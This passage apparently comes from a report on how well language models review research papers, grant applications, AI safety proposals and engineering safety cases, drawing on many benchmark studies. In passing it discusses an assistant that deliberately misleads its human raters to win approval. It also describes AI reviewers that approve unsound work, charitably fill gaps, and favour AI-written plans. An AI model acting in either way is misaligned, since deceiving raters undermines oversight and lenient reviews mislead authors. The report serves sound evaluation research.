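The reviewers may still have noticed some of the faults, because Dycke and Gurevych measured changes in the reviews and did not check whether a review named the fault. A reviewer that named it but dropped another complaint about soundness could have produced no measurable change. To check that their method could detect a good reviewer, they simulated one that added a comment about the fault and lowered its score. The simulated reviewer stood out clearly on all three measures, so the real ones evidently didn't regularly respond that way.

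The reviews also changed a lot after harmless edits. Depending on the system, only 27% to 57% of the distinct points in the old and new reviews appeared in both. This is another reason not to treat an objection as resolved just because it disappears after a rewording.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, GPT-5.5 found at least two-thirds of the general issues with either prompt. Those issues included contradictions between a paper's methods and its results. Finding such contradictions is a related skill, but a contradiction between two passages is easier to point to than a conclusion that goes slightly beyond its evidence.

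In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a 2026 conference. The study is recent, but it tested two older open models that can read images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. They found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when the prompt told them to check particular things, such as the abstract's numbers against the tables. With the ordinary prompt, neither model caught any planted error that reversed the direction of a trend.

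Giving these models the figures as well as the text made them find fewer errors and award higher scores. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway. The scores were almost useless as a guide to quality. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8, while the models' averages stayed between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group of papers.

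### Missing material

A reader can spot a contradiction by comparing two passages, but has to know what a paper should contain to spot an omission. In *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) created 1,000 test cases by weakening 500 papers on language processing. Among other changes, they removed comparisons with rival methods, narrowed the data, or cut the experiments that show what each part of a method contributes. GPT-4o found 52.0% of these weaknesses, while people found 86.0%.

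The test made that figure easier for GPT-4o to reach. The prompt named the aspect of the paper to examine, such as experimental design, and the model could suggest three weaknesses. A suggestion counted as a hit if it named the right category of problem, so a routine request for more baselines would count whenever the paper lacked a baseline. Xu and colleagues scored the content of the criticisms separately, from 0 for a miss to 5 for a specific and relevant point. GPT-4o averaged 1.34 and people averaged 3.52.

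Many of these weaknesses would be shallow objections to a safety proposal, but the study still shows what helps a model detect omissions. GPT-4o's detection rate rose by 12 points when the researchers gave it extracts from related papers, presumably because the extracts showed what similar papers normally contain. An unusual safety proposal may have no similar documents to compare it with.

Grant proposals are closer to safety proposals because they describe work that has not yet been done. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, weakened six real applications to a British research funder in 42 ways. Among other changes, they inflated budgets, compressed timetables, removed key staff and made the methods vague. Because the applications were confidential, the researchers ran a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on their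 own machines. It detected 21.2% of the weaknesses across all trials.

The researchers compared three ways of using the model, giving one point for a clear detection and half a point for a partial one. Reading the whole application at once scored an average of 0.17, while reviewing it section by section scored 0.29. The most elaborate method was a "council of personas", in which the same model wrote reviews as five characters, including a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic. The characters ranked each other's reviews, and a chair merged them. The council also scored 0.17, despite using far more computation than the single reading.

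One likely reason is that a single model played all five characters, so they tend to miss the same flaws. The chair's instructions may have made this worse, since it gave less weight to unusual comments and could have discarded a correct objection that only one character had raised. Majority voting tends to lose such objections, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

The results differed sharply by type of weakness. The model scored highest, averaging 0.41, when the application no longer fitted the funder's aims, although Thorne and colleagues had created this mismatch by altering the funding call instead of the application. It scored lowest on clarity, at 0.06, and never noted that explanations of acronyms were missing after the researchers deleted them. Thorne and colleagues suggest that language models work out what unclear text probably means instead of pointing out that it is unclear.

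That habit of filling in gaps could be dangerous in a review of a safety proposal. If the newcomer never explains how raters would recognise a false report, a helpful model might assume that the raters can. The evidence for the habit is thin, since it comes from six applications and one small model. A current model would probably score well above 21.2%, but it is less clear whether it would also stop filling in gaps.

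### Real errors in research papers

Planted errors may differ from the ones that researchers make by accident. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, therefore assembled SPOT, a set of 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. Of these errors, 32 were serious enough for a retraction. OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models in the main comparison, finding 21.1% of the errors, but only 6.1% of its flags matched a known error. Son and colleagues counted the other flags as false alarms, although a few could have been real errors that nobody had recorded.

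The average combines very different results for different types of error. When o3 had four attempts at each paper, it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, which made up more than a quarter of the set. The first figure is more relevant to a text-only safety proposal.

Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, used only the equation and proof errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers, a total of 29 errors in 26 papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors. Google's tool, which uses the same model, found 89.7% (26 of 29).

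The tool first divides a paper into segments and assigns more computation to the harder ones. A separate agent examines each segment with the whole paper available for context, and another agent merges the reports and uses web search to remove invented references and theorems. In one mathematics paper on dual Banach spaces, the plain model accepted a false claim. The tool constructed a counterexample, which exposed a gap that invalidated the main theorem.

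Jayaram and colleagues set their results beside o3's 21.1%, but the figures aren't comparable. The older figure comes from a test that included duplicated images and other errors that they left out. Their grading was also looser, because it accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. A person checked every grade, which makes the detections fairly credible. However, the comparison covers only the errors found, and an author would also want to know how many false alarms there were.

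Some of the success could also come from prior knowledge. The papers and their corrections were already public, so a 2026 model might have been trained on them, and the tool can search the web. When Teo and colleagues tested their own system on a different set of withdrawn papers, they switched off its literature search in case it found the authors' explanations for the withdrawals. The system identified the exact problem in 16% of the papers and a similar one in 26%. These figures may be too low, because some explanations were so vague ("a flaw in Lemma 9") that it is hard to tell whether a review found the same problem.

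The two systems that scored 26% and 90% on real errors were doing different jobs, so the gap isn't a contradiction. The first used an older model to write a general conference-style review. The second used a newer model and a lot of computation to look for technical mistakes.

The prompt alone can greatly change how many errors a model finds. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 2.4% of the planted mathematical errors in astrophysics papers with the one-sentence request for a referee report, and 45.2% with the structured prompt. In the Google test, where it had to write a detailed error report, it found 55.2% of the real errors. The last figure isn't strictly comparable because the errors differed, but an author would clearly do better to ask for the errors than for a review.

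### Errors that experts miss

The mistakes in the SPOT papers went unnoticed until after publication, so a model that finds one has caught something that at least some experts missed. When a question has a definite answer, a model can also check an expert's work without reading it, by solving the same problem independently. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) measured how well models solve such problems. Physicists supplied 50 unpublished research problems with checkable answers, nearly all of them numerical. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than any in the tests above, got 98% of the answers right when it could use the web and run programs, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

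A model this accurate could help experts find mistakes in their calculations. If its answer differs from the expert's, at least one answer is wrong, and people can compare the two calculations to look for the mistake.

An author can use the same method on any part of a proposal that has a definite answer. In the approval-rating example, the newcomer could give a model the ratings for honest and false reports and ask when lying is the better strategy, without mentioning what the proposal assumes. A good model should derive the threshold of 5/8. It can't simply agree with the newcomer's conclusion because it never sees it. The choice of model still matters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model, solved only 54% of the physics problems under the same conditions.

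Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists do such calculations only after they have built a theory, decided what to ask of it and turned the question into something they can calculate. A fatal flaw in a safety proposal can easily arise at one of these earlier stages. The newcomer might calculate the average rating correctly and still be wrong to treat it as a measure of safety.

### Flaws that these tests leave out

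Researchers who plant errors need to know for certain whether a review found them, so they tend to choose errors that a reader can confirm from the document. Xi and colleagues required every error to be detectable from the paper's text alone, and Son and colleagues removed errors that a reader could confirm only with outside data or code. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded questions about significance, missing controls and inadequate experiments. These choices are sensible for a benchmark, but they exclude many of the flaws that would defeat a safety proposal.

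One such flaw is the lack of a threat model, which is an account of what could go wrong, what would cause it and what abilities that cause would have. The approval-rating proposal doesn't account for an assistant that deliberately misleads its raters. The proposal doesn't contradict itself, and a model could verify every number in it without noticing the problem. The closest evidence is from the tests with missing material. Only one of those used proposals for future work, and its detection rates were among the lowest.

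A proposal can also rest on a wrong assumption. The newcomer assumes that people who disapprove of harm will give harmful behaviour low ratings, but that assumption fails when they can't see the harm. A reviewer needs outside knowledge to raise this objection. Recent models have plenty, and the danger of training on human approval is so well known that many of them would probably mention it. They may even find a famous flaw like this more easily than a flipped sign in a minor equation.

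An assumption that nobody has yet criticised in print is a harder test. The citation results give some idea of how much familiarity matters. With the same structured prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 58% of citation errors in machine learning but only 18% in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the models' better knowledge of machine-learning papers and partly to the machine-learning errors being easier to recognise without looking up the source. If detection depends that much on what a model already knows, a review is likely to help an author with a new idea less than one who has reinvented an old idea.

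Finally, a proposal may be correct but irrelevant to the real problem. For example, a flawless experiment on tasks that raters can check may provide little evidence about tasks that they can't. None of the planted errors makes a relevant paper irrelevant, since the researchers assumed the original work was valuable.

A more direct test would give a model old safety proposals whose fatal flaws are now well understood, and check whether it can find those flaws without having read about them. Experienced researchers disagree so much about safety proposals that the test would probably have to start with the few flaws that nearly all of them accept.

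## Comparisons with experts judging research proposals

Many weaknesses in a proposal, such as an unimportant research question, cannot be checked against an answer key, so researchers test AI reviewers on them by comparing the models' judgements with those of experts. This measures agreement rather than how often a model detects flaws, because a model can prefer the same proposals as an expert without being able to say what is wrong with the others.

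### Choosing between AI safety proposals

The closest test to the newcomer's situation is TASTE, which Baig and colleagues published at Anthropic in August 2026. A model reads two AI safety proposals and has to pick the one an experienced researcher preferred.

Baig and colleagues began with 93 project ideas that professional researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. They had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that could have led to those ideas, then write new proposals to answer those questions. One question was what research would help when defences do well in tests but fail against new attacks. After several rounds of mostly automated selection, they had 45 questions with three short proposals each.

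Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the results. Four of them scored each proposal from 1, for typical chatbot output, to 5, for the level of a full-time researcher. They first worked alone, and their preferences matched only 53% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose to 68% for judgements reported with strong confidence and stayed near chance for the rest.

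Discussion probably helped because some of the disagreements came from simple mistakes. In 17% of all disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Others were harder to settle. Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, caused 23%, and different views on how much importance, novelty and practicality should count caused another 21%.

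For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Scores from researchers who weren't in the same discussion agreed with these preferences about 77% of the time, and this is the estimate of human performance.

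Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest of 19 models, at 60%. Random guessing would score 50%, and Opus 5 (51%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (48%) scored close to that, although both were among the strongest models for other work. Baig and colleagues put the uncertainty at about ten percentage points either way for each model. Even 60% is weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 models guessing at random would score about 60% on average.

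Other results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which is hard to attribute to chance, but only 31% on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

This is probably because models favoured whichever proposal answered the question better, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised the average score of five leading models on those pairs by 17 points. There were only eighteen pairs, but nearly every model did badly on them. This could matter a lot to an author, because a model that judges a plan by how well it answers the author's question may well miss that the question is wrong. For example, the newcomer's fatal mistake is asking how best to maximise human approval.

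Baig and colleagues also had models compare the proposals on one quality at a time. Five models' judgements of novelty correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but had little relation to the models' own preferences. The models' preferences mostly followed their judgements of importance, which correlated only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). An author may therefore learn more by asking a model whether an idea is new than by asking whether it is good.

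### How large the gap is

The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is less reliable than it looks. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each. On the 52 pairs without them, the human estimate falls to 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, a gap of 8 points. The labels also come from researchers who were confident and had discussed the proposals, while each model judged alone. A researcher working alone would score lower.

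The wording of the request also matters. For the main results, Baig and colleagues asked each model to predict how a particular researcher had scored the proposals. When they instead asked for the model's own judgement, which is what an author would want, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%. The intervals are wide, so some of that movement is probably noise.

A more basic limit is that TASTE measures preference, so it doesn't require a model to find flaws, even when the better of two proposals has a fatal one. One model wrote all the proposals, and they were screened for quality, so they may lack the mistakes newcomers make. Researchers also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, which is enough to form a view of a project but not to examine its argument closely.

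### Approving unsound proposals

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models for a verdict on each proposal individually, which is what an author with one proposal needs. They started with papers submitted from 2022 to 2026 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference whose reviewers score each paper for soundness. To turn the finished papers back into proposals, they had a model extract each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan and leave out the results. They dropped papers with middling scores or much disagreement between reviewers. Of the remaining 1,099, reviewers had rated 458 as unsound and 641 as sound.

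Twelve models, the newest from early 2026, judged the proposals. With an ordinary prompt, they approved an average of 74.0% of the unsound proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 was the strictest but still approved 35% of the unsound ones, while Llama 3.3 70B approved 98%.

Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a proposal unless the evidence for its rigour was clear. Approval of unsound proposals fell to 19.9%, but approval of sound ones also fell, to 36.2%. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, so its verdicts were no help in telling sound proposals from unsound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, rejecting 72% of the unsound proposals and approving 66% of the sound ones.

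The conference reviewers had seen the results, so some of their low scores may reflect failures that nobody could have predicted from the plan. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. With the ordinary prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

The paper doesn't report how well the researchers themselves matched the conference reviewers, but its percentages are precise enough to work that out.

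| Who judged the 327 proposals | Unsound proposals rejected | Sound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, ordinary prompt | 34.7% | 83.5% |
| Average of 12 models, strict prompt | 84.2% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 72.6% | 56.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 81.2% | 41.4% |
| Researchers, from the plan alone | 91.8% | 58.0% |

The researchers rejected far more of the unsound proposals than GPT-5.4 did, and approved about as many of the sound ones. Each judged proposals alone, so discussion can't explain their advantage. They also rejected 42% of the proposals that conference reviewers had rated as sound, so some good work evidently looks doubtful before its results are known.

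A strict prompt makes a model's approval more informative and its rejection less so. The figures here assume that "unsound" means having a fatal flaw, and they use the average rates on the full set. An approval with the ordinary prompt multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.740/0.918, or about 0.81, which lowers the newcomer's probability of a flaw from 0.90 to 0.88. An approval with the strict prompt lowers it to 0.83. A professional who starts at 0.50 should go up to 0.76 after a rejection with the ordinary prompt, but only to 0.56 after one with the strict prompt, because a strict reviewer also rejects most sound work.

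A model can notice a flaw and still give the wrong verdict. One proposal claimed that a speech-processing method would be efficient but listed no measurements of efficiency. GPT-5.4 pointed out the omission and approved the proposal anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the measurements might be covered implicitly. Thorne and colleagues suspected the same habit of filling in gaps in their test on grant applications. When a model identifies a flaw but approves the proposal, as GPT-5.4 did, an author would do better to read the objections and ignore the verdict.

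The models did detect blatant faults. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and measurements in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. This fits the planted-error tests, in which models usually found severe mistakes more easily than subtle ones.

It is less clear why the models approve so many proposals. Searching the literature doesn't solve the problem, since a tool that retrieves earlier work before scoring each method still approved about two-thirds of the unsound proposals at the strictest threshold Ho and colleagues tried. A Qwen model approved 81% of the unsound proposals both before and after it was trained to follow instructions, which is some evidence against sycophancy, an obvious possible explanation.

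### A preference for AI-written plans

Many newcomers use a chatbot to both write and review their proposal. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues tested whether reviewers treat chatbot-written proposals differently. For each of eight research projects, a human expert and three chatbots each wrote a one-page plan from the same title, background and goal. Four senior physicists and two AI models scored the 32 plans without being told who wrote them.

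The physicists gave the human plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the human plans 3.59 and the AI plans 4.47, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5's scores showed nearly the same gap. ChatGPT Pro didn't favour plans from its own maker's chatbot any more than Claude did, so the higher scores seem to reflect a general AI style. The gap was widest for clarity and structure, where both models gave the AI plans close to full marks. The physicists rated the human plans slightly higher on whether the methods suited the goal.

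The AI reviewers preferred the AI plans in all eight projects, while the physicists preferred the human plan in five. The sample is small, the physicists often disagreed with each other, and mid-2025 chatbots wrote the AI plans. If the same holds for safety proposals, having a chatbot tidy up a draft could raise its AI score by most of a point without any improvement an expert would recognise. TASTE can't reveal this bias because a model wrote both proposals in every pair.

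*IdeaTaste* (2026) also found that AI-written proposals look better than they are. Blinded expert reviewers compared AI proposals with papers that human researchers later published. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

### Whether expert opinion is a fair standard

All these studies treat experts' opinions as correct, but experts can be wrong. A model that noticed a real flaw the experts had missed would lose marks for it. In TASTE, each label is one researcher's preference, and one researcher supplied 38 of the labels. For 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the comparison scores from other researchers contradicted the label.

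Experts' opinions of a proposal can also change once someone carries it out. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, describes a comparison in which researchers rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones. When other researchers carried out the ideas, the advantage of the AI ideas disappeared.

People usually defend expert opinion by saying that the alternatives are worse, and for most of them that seems right. *TastyBench* scores models on predicting how quickly papers gather citations, but its creators suspect that citations are a flawed measure of quality. Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025), in *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, plan to use the journals where papers are eventually published, but acknowledge that these don't reveal a paper's true quality either. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction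 Choice*, compare what models choose to study next with what a paper's authors chose, without treating the authors' choices as correct.

Carrying out the proposals is a better standard where possible, and researchers have used it to test models newer than those in TASTE. Kanke had six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, propose 415 small experiments based on recent papers about language processing. Other AI agents then ran nearly all of them. The models predicted the outcomes better than a simple base rate would, but there was no clear evidence that the experiment a model ranked first was more valuable than the one it wrote first. AI auditors judged which experiments were valuable, so the test still relies partly on opinion.

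*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models fixed problems with a measurable score. Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert while using less than half as much computing power for its experiments. So current models can be excellent at research when each experiment shows whether they are getting closer, but there is no such score for a proposal to control an AI that nobody has built.

Expert opinion is probably the best standard available for these proposals, but it is a limited one. The TASTE researchers often agreed with people they hadn't talked to, so something in the proposals must have led them to the same view. It may have been the proposals' quality or the taste of a small community, since all ten researchers came from two organisations. A model that scores at chance doesn't share their view, but it might still be able to find a fatal flaw.

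Experts seem to agree more when they judge a single argument. For *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) collected 1,461 arguments against short texts on philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. Researchers rated how good each argument was, and models were tested on how closely they matched the ratings. This test makes up 60% of the index, which also covers logical consistency and decision theory. Opus 5 scored 73.6 on the index, where guessing scores 0 and noise in the human ratings limits the maximum to about 91. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024.

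Opus 5 was near chance in TASTE's main comparison, so judging an objection may be much easier for a model than judging a whole project. Cooper rated nearly all the arguments, so the test largely measures agreement with one person. Even so, it suggests that an author could usefully give a second model the proposal and each objection from the first review, and ask which objections, if correct, would defeat the main claim.

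### Why finished papers are easier

Models look much better when they rate finished papers. Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask the Model*, compared six models with paid experts who had reviewed 57 papers in economics and social science for The Unjournal, which commissions and publishes evaluations of research. Each model received only the paper and the instructions the experts had used. GPT-5 Pro's ranking of the papers by overall quality matched the experts' rankings at least as closely as those rankings matched each other. On several other criteria, the best models came close to the experts' level of agreement with each other.

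Part of the explanation is that ranking is easier than giving a verdict. Klotzbücher and colleagues found that the models' ratings fell within a narrow range. A model that gives every paper between 80 and 90 out of 100 can still rank them perfectly, but if the threshold for approval were 70, it would approve all of them. Similarly, the literature-search tool tested by Ho and colleagues approved nearly every proposal when the threshold was 7 out of 10 or lower, and only began to separate sound proposals from unsound ones at 8. An author with a single proposal gets a score but no ranking, so a high score may mean very little.

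Finished papers also give a reviewer more to judge, because they contain results, tests of whether the results hold up, and details of what the researchers did. A proposal only describes planned work, so the reviewer has to imagine how it could go wrong. The researchers who judged plans for Ho and colleagues also lacked this information, which may be why they rejected so much work that later satisfied reviewers. They responded to missing information with doubt, whereas the models, unless told to be strict, mostly gave the author the benefit of the doubt.

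Some of the models' success on finished papers may be because their training data included some of The Unjournal's published evaluations. Reinstein and colleagues plan to rule this out by using papers whose evaluations are not yet public. The studies also differ in the fields they cover and the models they test. Nobody has yet had the same model judge the same work both as a proposal and as a finished paper, so it is hard to say how much each explanation contributes.

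A model can also agree closely with experts on rank without raising the right objections. Klotzbücher and colleagues report that the models varied in how many of the experts' specific concerns they identified. For example, a model might rank a paper low because the writing is careless, while an expert ranks it low because the data can't support the conclusion. They agree on the rank, but the author can learn what to fix only from the expert's review.

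## Studies of AI review in safety engineering

A specific objection is more useful to an author than a score. Safety engineers have long based their reviews on objections. They write out the argument that a system is safe, then look for reasons to doubt each part of it. Researchers have recently asked language models to help find these reasons. The systems are mostly cars, medical devices and other machines that engineers understand fairly well, so the task is probably easier than reviewing a plan to control an AI that nobody has built.

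### A safety case and three defeaters

A safety case contains claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. Suppose an engineer claims that a small drone's battery holds enough charge for an eight-minute flight. The evidence is the battery monitor's log of two one-minute test flights, each of which used 5% of the charge. The argument is that, at that rate, an eight-minute flight will use about 40%, which leaves plenty to spare.

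A defeater is a reason to doubt one of these parts. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) collects many examples, some of which fit this case. A strong wind could drain the battery much faster, which would make the claim false however well the tests went. The inference is weak even if the log is accurate, because two one-minute flights may not show how the battery behaves over eight minutes. If nobody has calibrated the battery monitor, the evidence may be wrong.

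The approval-rating proposal has the same structure. The newcomer claims that the assistant is safe, offers its high ratings as evidence, and argues that people give harmful behaviour low ratings. The fatal flaw is a defeater of that inference.

Real safety cases are much longer. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that one for an air traffic control system may run to over 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. Safety cases come from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that leading AI developers have now adopted the idea in their safety policies.

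### Hazard analysis

A safety case can address only the dangers that somebody has thought of, and hazard analysis is the systematic search for those dangers. In one widely used method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of what controls what. For every control action, they ask whether it would be dangerous to leave it out, to perform it at all, to mistime it, or to stop it too early or too late. An aircraft's automatic brakes, for example, are dangerous if they engage during take-off or fail to engage in an emergency landing. The engineers then work out what could cause each dangerous case. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly confident of having found every significant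 risk.

### Generating defeaters

In an early test, *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time from two safety cases, one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one for a drone battery. Analysts had already recorded 123 defeaters for the two cases, and two of the researchers compared these with the model's answers. GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the known defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17 (14%).

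That is a high detection rate for such an old model, but the misses matter more than one would expect from their number, because many were defeaters about an unstated assumption. For example, one claim was that a safety mechanism would act correctly unless it lost a 10 MHz signal. The analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, but GPT-3.5 did not raise this issue. The newcomer made the same kind of mistake about ratings.

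GPT-3.5 also suggested five reasonable defeaters for the drone battery that the analysts had overlooked. One was that the drone might have to keep dodging bird attacks, which do happen. Other suggestions were repetitive or far-fetched, such as doubts about budgets. Gohar and Lutz don't report how many useless suggestions the model made, so we don't know how much an engineer would have to read to find the useful ones.

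*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes a study that gives a better idea of the workload. GPT-4 generated 171 defeaters for parts of the Large Hadron Collider case and a case for a car's adaptive cruise control. Three reviewers judged that about 52% of them stated concretely what was wrong, where in the case it was and why it mattered, and that only about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair.

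Eight practitioners also used the system while developing safety cases, and added about 32% of its suggestions to their own work. Roughly 23% of the defeaters came only from the people and 30% only from the model. These figures don't show whether the practitioners were right to reject the other suggestions, and the study would have counted an important objection among them as useless.

### Deciding which defeaters are good

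Even experts find it hard to sort good defeaters from bad ones. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) re-examined the GPT-4 defeaters from Viger's study. Two reviewers had independently marked each one from 0 to 2 on how well it stated what was wrong, where and why. On "why", they gave the same mark to 42 of 75 cruise-control defeaters (56%), while chance alone would produce about 57% agreement. They agreed more often on the other parts, but never more than moderately.

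Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a small program to do the marking. They report an average accuracy score of 0.84 out of 1, but they tested it on defeaters that the reviewers had mostly disagreed about, so there was often no single correct mark. It scored between 0.43 and 0.69 when measured against each reviewer separately.

The program also gave the top mark on the "what" and "why" parts 92% of the time, while the two reviewers gave it 55% and 68% of the time. An engineer who used the program to shorten a list of objections would keep nearly all of them. A more basic problem is that these marks measure how clearly and reasonably a defeater is stated. A well-stated objection can still be shallow, and the program has no way to pick out the one that defeats the main claim.

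### Reviewing whole safety cases

Yu and colleagues asked models to review complete cases written in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing a safety case as a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. They used four published cases: two for driving systems, one for a pump that delivers painkillers, and one for the security of a messaging server. Four models reviewed each case under four criteria, with three prompts and five repetitions, which produced 960 reviews. Two researchers agreed on rating guidelines, and one of them then rated every review.

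The criterion closest to the search for a fatal flaw is whether the premises support the conclusions. The table gives the average ratings for this criterion, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Informativeness means how concretely a review explains problems and fixes. The detailed prompt included step-by-step instructions and a worked example.

| Model | Informativeness, plain prompt | Informativeness, detailed prompt | Usefulness, plain prompt | Usefulness, detailed prompt |
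|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.65 | 1.30 | 4.55 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.95 | 1.20 | 3.85 | 3.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.00 | 1.10 | 3.40 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.85 | 1.20 | 4.15 | 3.55 |

The detailed prompt raised informativeness by almost two points on average, to nearly perfect, but usefulness by only about 0.7. A review can therefore become much more specific without becoming much more helpful. This can mislead newcomers, who may have little besides the level of detail to judge a review by.

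The pump's safety case included an unsupported claim that the designers had dealt with the danger of delivering too much painkiller. DeepSeek-R1 identified the gap and recommended adding test results or a hazard analysis. Gemini 2.0 Flash also identified it, but in the same review wrongly reported that a claim about delivering too little had no support. The two claims had the same label, which seems to have caused the error.

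All four models sometimes missed unsupported claims, even though finding them takes little expertise. They also flagged documents that the safety cases cited but the researchers hadn't supplied. An author can avoid some of these false alarms by giving the model the cited documents, or at least telling it that they exist.

The models also scored the cases themselves, and their average scores all fell between 2.5 and 3.75 out of 5. The similar averages mostly reflect a tendency to score near the middle rather than consensus. In nine of twelve comparisons, the models agreed on individual scores less often than chance would predict.

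Another approach is to have a model translate claims into formal logic, so that ordinary software can check how they fit together. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, tried this with Gemini Pro on 285 claims from real safety cases. The translation changed or lost the meaning of 36 of them (13%), for instance by dropping the phrase "necessary to support safe operations". Translating the logic back into English exposed many of these errors, but it can miss others because a mistranslated claim can still come back as fluent English.

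### Helping with hazard analysis

The most impressive results come from *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave GPT-4o an aircraft braking example from the STPA handbook and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios, which describe how a loss could happen. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. They rated 49 of the loss scenarios correct and useful.

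The second result is less impressive than it looks, because 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned hazards from other examples in the handbook, which were also in the prompt. One was that a communication error could stop a satellite from collecting scientific data, which has nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes. The raters counted all 22 as correct and useful. Raeisdanaei and colleagues argue that a scenario needs only to match a listed hazard, but an engineer working on the brakes would have to discard these 22. That leaves 27 useful scenarios out of 50, or 54%, which is close to the results of two earlier evaluations they cite, in which about half or fewer of a model's outputs were correct.

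In a smaller test, GPT-4o decided which hazards could lead to which losses. It found every link in the handbook, and some of its apparent false alarms turned out to be links missing from the handbook. For example, the handbook didn't link a bystander's unnecessary exposure to radiation with injury to a bystander. Models seem well suited to this kind of dull, exhaustive cross-checking, and an author could use them to compare the risks listed in a proposal with the safeguards.

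These tests didn't measure whether GPT-4o missed any important hazards. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on language models in safety engineering and lists missed rare hazards, duplicate entries and generic entries as recurring problems. Rare hazards are often the ones that matter most. For example, a serious accident with a drug pump may require a misleading alarm, a hurried nurse and an unusually sensitive patient all at once.

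### NASA researchers' objections

NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, think nobody has yet shown that language models are fit for these uses. They found 14 works that proposed using models to write safety cases, suggest defeaters or translate arguments into logic. Only eight described a test of whether the idea worked, and Graydon and Lehman found none of the tests convincing.

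Some researchers tested models on safety-case notation, for example by asking whether one element of a diagram can have several children. The answers are in online manuals, and knowing the notation doesn't show that a model can judge whether an aircraft is safe. Others, including Gohar and Lutz, checked whether a model could reproduce parts of a safety case that people had written, but the model might have seen the case in its training data. The examples were also small, came from academic papers, and lacked much of the material that aviation standards require.

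Graydon and Lehman also question what the generated defeaters add. Some published examples are failures, such as a loss of power, that a competent hazard analysis should already cover. If the analysis does cover them, a tool might score well at finding defeaters but give engineers little new information.

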